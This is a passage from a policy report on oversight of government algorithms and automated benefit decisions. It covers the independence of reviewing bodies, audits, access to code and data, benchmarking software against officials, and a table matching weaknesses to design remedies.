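| Privacy board members | None stated | An appeals court suspended their reinstatement in July 2025 |
| Inspectors general | 30 days' notice to Congress, with detailed reasons | A judge found the dismissals unlawful in September 2025 but reinstated nobody |
| A Federal Trade Commission member | Removal only for cause | The Supreme Court struck down the protection in June 2026 |

Congress may still be able to protect a body that only investigates agencies. The Supreme Court tied executive power to acting against private parties, for example by regulating or suing them, and a watchdog does neither. But the Court also reasoned that all power within the executive branch belongs to the president, and that reasoning would cover watchdogs too.

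Placing the watchdog under the legislature, like the Government Accountability Office, avoids the problem. In *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, a Georgetown University report, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) considered this for their proposed Office of Government Integrity, which would look for misuse of government software and data. They preferred an independent agency because they doubted that Congress would restrain the executive firmly enough. *Slaughter* came eight weeks after they published the report and makes their choice much riskier.

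The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. Such rules restrain a regulator that might do too much, but a quorum rule also lets a government stop a watchdog from acting by dismissing enough of its members. A reviewing body therefore needs a rule that lets any remaining member, or the permanent staff, finish an inquiry and publish it.

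In parliamentary systems, the legislature can appoint an ombudsman by a large majority for a single long term, so that she never has to seek reappointment from people she has criticised. The drawbacks are that a poor ombudsman also serves the full term and that a minority can block every candidate. The American cases show that notice requirements and statutes that did not address removal failed to keep overseers in office, but they do not show which arrangement would have succeeded.

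A government can also weaken a reviewing body by cutting its budget. If the legislature sets the body's funding for several years at once, ministers cannot answer a hostile report with a cut in the next budget. Finance ministries can reasonably object that hospitals and schools get no such guarantee. The case for guaranteed funding rests on international standards and on threats that ombudsmen have reported, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of bodies with and without guaranteed funding would be.

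### Choosing what to inspect

The Europol inquiry began without a complaint, and hardly anyone in the datasets could have made one. This is the best argument for letting reviewing bodies open inquiries on their own initiative. But a body that is free to choose its cases can avoid powerful agencies. Choosing some cases at random could reduce that risk.

Random selection also tests whether agencies classify their own systems honestly. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an official inventory in which American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI and rated 445 of them "high-impact". Auditors who examined only those 445 would miss any dangerous system with a low rating, the problem that Dutch auditors warned about. If they also drew 60 of the other 3,166 at random and found every rating correct, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of that group,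 or about 158 systems, had too low a rating. Agencies may complain that such audits waste time on harmless software, but checking a system's rating takes much less work than a full audit.

### Technical staff and access to code and data

The lawyer for the Arkansas home care claimants obtained the state's algorithm as a 21-page printout that was very hard to scrutinise. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, see the narrow ruling on public notice in that case as a sign that courts and claimants lack technical capacity. Reviewing bodies can acquire that capacity. The Netherlands Court of Audit, for example, employed people who could analyse every algorithm it examined.

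Skilled staff are expensive and hard to keep. Cohen and colleagues describe American federal hiring as slow, particularly for technical posts, and worry about officials who leave for the companies they dealt with. They propose a two-year ban on senior and mid-level technologists joining suppliers of their former agency. Critics reply that a fixed ban may discourage some people from entering government. Technical staff may also fail to bring public support, since participants in the Chinese experiment on supervisors rated expert groups slightly below citizens.

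Reviewers also need evidence beyond the program itself. Engstrom and Ho give the example of a facial recognition model whose code looks faultless but works badly on darker skin because the training data included too few dark-skinned people. A model may also have changed since the decision under review. Even with full disclosure of the model, reviewers cannot tell how officials use it, and staff with heavy caseloads may approve whatever it recommends. A power to compel evidence should therefore cover training data, earlier versions, and records of when staff followed or rejected the software's advice.

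A body with such access to every government database could leak or misuse the contents. Cohen and colleagues would give their proposed office read-only access and no direct access to citizens' personal data. They would make it a crime for its staff to intentionally copy data out, and would record everything the office did in logs that nobody could alter. These limits suit an office that looks for unauthorised access better than they suit an auditor, who cannot tell whether a claimant should have received a benefit without seeing the claimant's file. The auditor could have a small team read a sample of files under the same logging rules.

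Article 77 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives some reviewing bodies a legal right to documents. As adopted in 2024, it covers national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. They can demand any documentation that the Act requires for certain high-risk AI systems, if they need it for their work. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. If the documents do not show whether there has been a breach, the body can ask the regulator that enforces the Act to organise a technical test of the system.

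Article 77 took effect on 2 August 2026, but agencies and suppliers do not yet have to produce much of the documentation. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2024 Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Until these duties apply, an equality body may have the right to request an assessment that no agency or supplier has been required to write.

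Article 77 also leaves out simpler software, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Those probably include a program like the one that miscounted Danielle Johnson's wages, or one that applied the Dutch all-or-nothing repayment rule. A national law on access could cover every automated decision, as the Australian information commissioner recommended for disclosure.

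### Pausing a harmful system

Software can keep harming people while a reviewing body investigates. The Austrian job-seeker case shows why a regulator might want the power to stop a system and why agencies fear that power. The regulator's ban ended the project before the employment service won in court. Cohen and colleagues would not let their proposed office block an agency's work, because they think overseers with too much power can obstruct useful programmes.

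A narrower power would let the reviewing body pause harmful actions while the rest of the system kept running. Suppose software sends 1,000 debt notices a week, and an ombudsman thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that 300 of them are false. A 12-week pause would spare an expected

0.6 × 300 × 12 = 2,160

people a false demand. The agency could still collect the genuine debts afterwards. If the same software also pays benefits, a pause on payments would hurt the people whom the ombudsman meant to protect.

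The pause could lapse after 12 weeks unless a court extended it, so an agency with a lawful system would not have to wait years for an appeal. Agencies would still lose money if debtors moved away or spent what they owed. The Austrian case supports a time limit, but one case is not enough to establish how long it should be.

### Answers by a deadline and reports to the legislature

Australia's health department "noted" the Ombudsman's call for a human override of its aged care tool, which committed it to nothing. A reviewing body could require the agency to accept or reject each recommendation within 60 days, give reasons and set a date for completion. If the agency merely noted a recommendation, that would legally count as a rejection. Vanberg's work on courts suggests that this might help by making defiance easier to notice.

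A deadline is easy to set, but agencies can meet it by promising repairs they never make. The reviewing body would therefore have to test the system to confirm the repair, and someone outside the agency would have to act if the agency had not made it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone changes much, and their definition of real oversight includes fixed consequences for serious abuses. Yet the office they propose could only alert Congress, the White House and the public, so it would depend on the goodwill of others as much as an ombudsman does.

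Laying every report before the legislature stops a minister from keeping it quiet and lets a committee ask questions about it. This worked slowly at best in the Netherlands, where the ombudsman's 2017 report was public for two years before most families got any help. Committees may also lack the time and knowledge to use a technical report. Cohen and colleagues describe American committees as short of resources and staffed largely by generalists.

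### Comparing software with manual decisions

None of these powers shows how often a system is wrong. Engstrom and Ho propose that agencies measure this through *prospective benchmarking*, which compares the software's decisions with officials' decisions while the software is in use.

1. When the agency introduces the software, it sets aside some cases at random.
2. Officials decide those cases in the usual way, without the software's help.
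3. The agency uses the software for all the other cases.
4. It compares the two groups on results, errors, bias and time spent.
5. It repeats the exercise, because the software, the claimants and the law may all change.

When software is assigned at random, the groups with and without it otherwise differ only by chance. The US Social Security Administration had a tool that grouped similar disability cases, and it compared offices that volunteered to use the tool with offices that refused. The volunteers may have had better managers, so a lower error rate among them would not have shown that the tool worked.

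The number of cases set aside determines what the comparison can reveal, and Engstrom and Ho leave that number open. Suppose officials refuse 20 per cent of applications. If the software decides so many cases that chance hardly affects its own refusal rate, the smallest difference that a set of n manual cases has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / n)

The table applies this formula at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The last column assumes an official spends one hour on each case and works 40 hours a week.

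| Cases decided manually | Smallest difference likely to show | Work for one official |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.2 percentage points | 2.5 weeks |
| 400 | 5.6 points | 10 weeks |
| 1,600 | 2.8 points | 40 weeks |
| 10,000 | 1.1 points | 250 weeks |

An agency has to decide four times as many cases by hand to halve the difference it can detect between the software's decisions and its officials'. If the software decided a million applications a year and wrongly refused even one more in every 100 than officials did, 10,000 more people a year would be wrongly refused, and a sample of 1,600 cases would probably not reveal the difference.

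Differences are even harder to detect in small groups. If 5 per cent of applicants have a cognitive disability, a random sample of 1,600 cases will include about 80 of them. A difference within that group is likely to show only if it is at least 12.5 percentage points, so if the software refused them 5 points more often than officials do, the reviewers would probably miss it. The agency could instead draw 400 cases from that group alone. Cohen and colleagues similarly recommend that experts decide a share of cases without seeing the software's advice, concentrating on the kinds of case in which algorithms are known to do badly.

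The software could refuse the same 20 per cent of cases overall as the officials do and still refuse the wrong ones. To test for this, the agency can also run the software silently on the cases set aside. Suppose it disagrees with the officials on 160 of 1,600 cases, and a panel that does not know which answer came from the software finds the officials right in 100 and the software right in 60. If the two were equally accurate, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about 2 of every 1,000 such tests. The panel has to read only the 160 disputed files, because in the other 1,440 the officials and the software are either both right or both wrong.

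Engstrom and Ho acknowledge several weaknesses in the test. Officials who have worked with a tool for years may come to look only for the errors it flags, so the test needs people who did the job before the tool arrived. Staff who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard on the test cases, and those who like the tool may copy what they expect it to do. Both are harder to do when staff decide cases in teams. If the software is better than officials, the people whose cases the agency set aside for officials to decide get worse decisions, although nobody can know that before the test.

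Officials' decisions are a poor standard for judging software when the officials themselves apply the wrong rule. In the Dutch childcare benefit cases, a person following the all-or-nothing rule would have demanded the same €9,600 as a computer. Benchmarking can show that software departs from official practice, but a court or a lawyer has to judge whether that practice is lawful.

Agencies have little reason to volunteer for a test that might embarrass them. Engstrom and Ho suggest that Congress or the president could require it, or that courts could treat decisions by untested AI as arbitrary. Congress could also tell courts to defer more to agencies whose systems had passed. That would give agencies a reason to take the test, but someone else would have to draw the sample so that an agency couldn't choose easy cases.

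### Evidence and approval before use

Many laws let agencies use an algorithm as long as a person makes or checks the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for such oversight, and finds that they rarely cite evidence that it works. Green concludes from existing research that most people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them.

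In *Disparate Interactions*, a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people received a risk score and predicted how criminal defendants would behave before trial. Their predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they could not judge the score's accuracy. Evidence from working officials is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, found that staff who screened reports of child neglect in Pennsylvania were less likely to follow the software when it displayed a wrong score. Experience with real cases may help, so an agency should test its own staff before relying on them as a safeguard.

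Green also thinks weak oversight does harm, because it reassures the public about a bad system and shifts blame onto junior staff. Waldman and Martin's experiment supports the claim about reassurance, since having an overseer raised the ratings without reducing errors.

He proposes *institutional oversight* in two stages:

1. The agency writes a justification for using the algorithm. It must show that the algorithm respects basic rights, suits the decision and improves on what officials do alone. If it relies on human overseers, it must give evidence that they can do the job.
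2. The agency publishes the justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it through a democratic process.

Such a justification would have had to include the Australian ban on overriding aged care assessments, which a senator found in a user guide. Parliament could then have objected before the system started. The proposal also fits Stone and Mittelstadt's argument that coercive systems need democratic authorisation.

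The obvious drawback is delay, and an agency might keep a bad manual process because replacing it was too much trouble. Few members of the public will read a technical justification, but companies with something to sell will. Cohen and colleagues report that powerful firms now routinely flood American consultations with comments that support their position. An elected committee might therefore be a better way to review decisions than an open consultation, at least for the most serious ones.

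An agency cannot show that an algorithm works before using it on anyone, so a small trial would help. The legislature could let the agency use the software on 5 per cent of cases for six months and compare the results with manual decisions. Legislators would then have this evidence when they voted on wider use. Caputo suggests that the law define which later changes to a model are important enough to require a new procedure.

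### Using AI to read agency records

Reviewing bodies may soon have AI tools of their own. Caputo starts from a problem much older than software. Governments need experts to manage complex matters, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to follow what the experts do. The law has responded by requiring ever longer records. A recent change to one number in an American air pollution standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation.

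Caputo argues that language models could make records of agency decisions easier to examine by translating technical material and identifying the assumptions behind a decision. A parliamentary committee could ask, for example, which of an agency's estimates depended on one disputed study. He believes current systems can already search, summarise and classify records, provided that someone tests them for each use. He considers it more speculative that AI might verify whether a decision was right.

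A tool that flags relevant documents could save an ombudsman's staff a lot of reading. Suppose 50 documents in a collection of 100,000 show that officials knew about a fault. If the tool finds 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, the staff would have about 1,045 documents to read, including 45 of the 50. The five it missed could include the most important one, so the staff should also read a random sample of the documents it discarded.

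A reviewing body's tool can analyze only what the agency has recorded and handed over. It would not have found the instructions to lawyers that an Australian department withheld during the first Robodebt inquiry. If the agency and the reviewing body use the same language model, the model might also misinterpret a statute in the same way for both. The reviewing body's approval would then give the public little evidence that the agency had applied the statute correctly.

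Caputo would require agencies to keep a file on each AI system describing its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. One audit could support thousands of decisions, saving time. But the choice of auditor and standard would become the main safeguard, and a lenient auditor could protect a faulty system from every later lawsuit.

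### What courts cannot do and what agencies should not do alone

Cohen and colleagues think American law relies too heavily on courts to hold agencies to account. Judges expect an official to apply a general rule to one person's case and explain the result. A machine-learning system bases its answers on patterns in many people's data, and these answers may be impossible to explain individually. Individual appeals also rely on the people least able to notice and challenge a mistake. Even when they win, the ruling may help nobody else. After losing Robodebt cases, for example, the Australian department continued the scheme.

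One proposal is for reviewers to consider most appeals in groups. Suppose 30 per cent of appeals normally succeed, but claimants with one particular illness win 36 out of 60. A tribunal member who heard three of those appeals might uphold two and see nothing strange, since at the normal rate at least two out of three would succeed about 22 per cent of the time. Anyone who saw all 60 together would know that something was wrong. The agency would then have to reopen every affected decision, pay people who had never appealed, and apologise.

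A trained person would also guide claimants through the process. This person could report a troubling case but could not change the decision, and families and assessors had a similar complaint about the Australian aged care tool. People with rare problems might also fare badly in a system designed to detect patterns. Cohen and colleagues accept that the constitution requires some individual appeals, and they set aside the cost of their proposals.

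The criticism of courts applies more to repairing systems than to stopping them. The Idaho judge could not get the state to build a good budget tool, but he protected people's budgets for over a decade, which an office that can only issue warnings could not have done.

Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that legislatures can do much better than courts. Courts review decisions sporadically and address single errors, while legislators cannot predict which safeguards a system will need. He argues that software becomes part of how an agency manages its staff, which outsiders understand poorly. His main example is American disability benefits, where repeated reforms and lawsuits failed to make decisions accurate and consistent, while internal efforts did better in some cases.

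He therefore trusts *internal law* more, meaning the rules and procedures that an agency applies to itself. For AI, these rules are starting to require continuous testing, staff who understand the systems, and careful planning of how officials use a program's advice. Such rules would cover design choices that no court sees, such as the decision not to build a warning for large swings in income into universal credit.

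Internal law can fail because the people it restrains also control it. Engstrom and Ho describe Sunnyvale, a California city that American leaders praised in the 1990s for measuring its own performance. When its overall score fell, the city changed the weights in the formula, and when that did not help, it dropped the score. Internal warnings about the Dutch childcare benefits and Robodebt were correct, but senior officials did not act on them. Haim himself lists misaligned incentives among the obstacles to internal control.

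Inspectors general were supposed to be a more independent kind of internal control. Cohen and colleagues warn that they may follow the current administration's policy preferences when it is unclear who they answer to. The dismissals of inspectors general in 2025 gave those who remained another reason to follow those preferences.

American federal rules on AI are a form of internal law, and a new administration changed them within months. In March 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10. According to Abiri's summary, for AI that affected people's rights, the memorandum required public consultation, notice, monitoring, human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions. In April 2025 the office replaced it with M-25-21, telling agencies to speed up their use of AI.

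The current memorandum, from 2025, keeps many of the safeguards but applies them to a single category of "high-impact" uses. Agencies must test these systems before use, write an impact assessment, monitor results, train staff, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum dropped separate duties to tell people that AI had contributed to a decision against them, to let them opt for a human instead, and to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Claimants may therefore have a right to appeal without knowing that AI was involved. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive the remaining requirements.

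A sensible division of work would leave daily testing to the agency, which has the staff and the cases. An outside body would draw the random sample, check some of the results itself and publish the results. This answers much of Haim's objection, because the outsiders would not have to redesign the system or understand every part of it. An agency would also find it harder to abandon a measure that has become embarrassing, as Sunnyvale did.

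### Matching each weakness to a design choice

The table rates how well the evidence supports each choice for automated decisions, not how serious the weakness is.

| Weakness | Design choice | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The government dismisses overseers | Appointment by the legislature for one long term, with no quorum needed to publish | Moderate that weaker protections fail, weak on what works |
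| Budget cuts follow a hostile report | Funding set for several years | Weak, mostly standards and reported threats |
| People cannot see that software has harmed them | Own-motion inquiries and random audits | Moderate, from Europol and the Dutch audits |
| Reviewers do not understand the software | Technical staff | Moderate, from the Dutch audits |
| The agency holds the code, data and advice | Power to compel all of them, including old versions and staff records | Moderate, from cases in which secrecy blocked review. Article 77 is too new to judge |
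| Harm continues during an inquiry | Short pause on harmful actions, which a court can extend | Weak, one Austrian case shows the danger of an open-ended ban |
| The agency ignores or "notes" a finding | Public answer by a deadline and a report to the legislature | Weak, cases show long delays but do not test deadlines |
| Nobody knows the error rate | Benchmarking against a random set of manual decisions | Strong statistical basis, little evidence from use in agencies |
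| Officials approve whatever the software advises | Evidence that oversight works, then public approval before use | Moderate on the problem, approval untested |
| Records are too long to read | AI tools for reviewing bodies | Weak, mostly proposals |
| An appeal corrects only one case | Grouped appeals and correction of every affected decision | Moderate on the problem, remedy largely untested |
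| The agency controls its own tests | Outside body draws the sample and publishes the results | Moderate on the problem, weak on the remedy |
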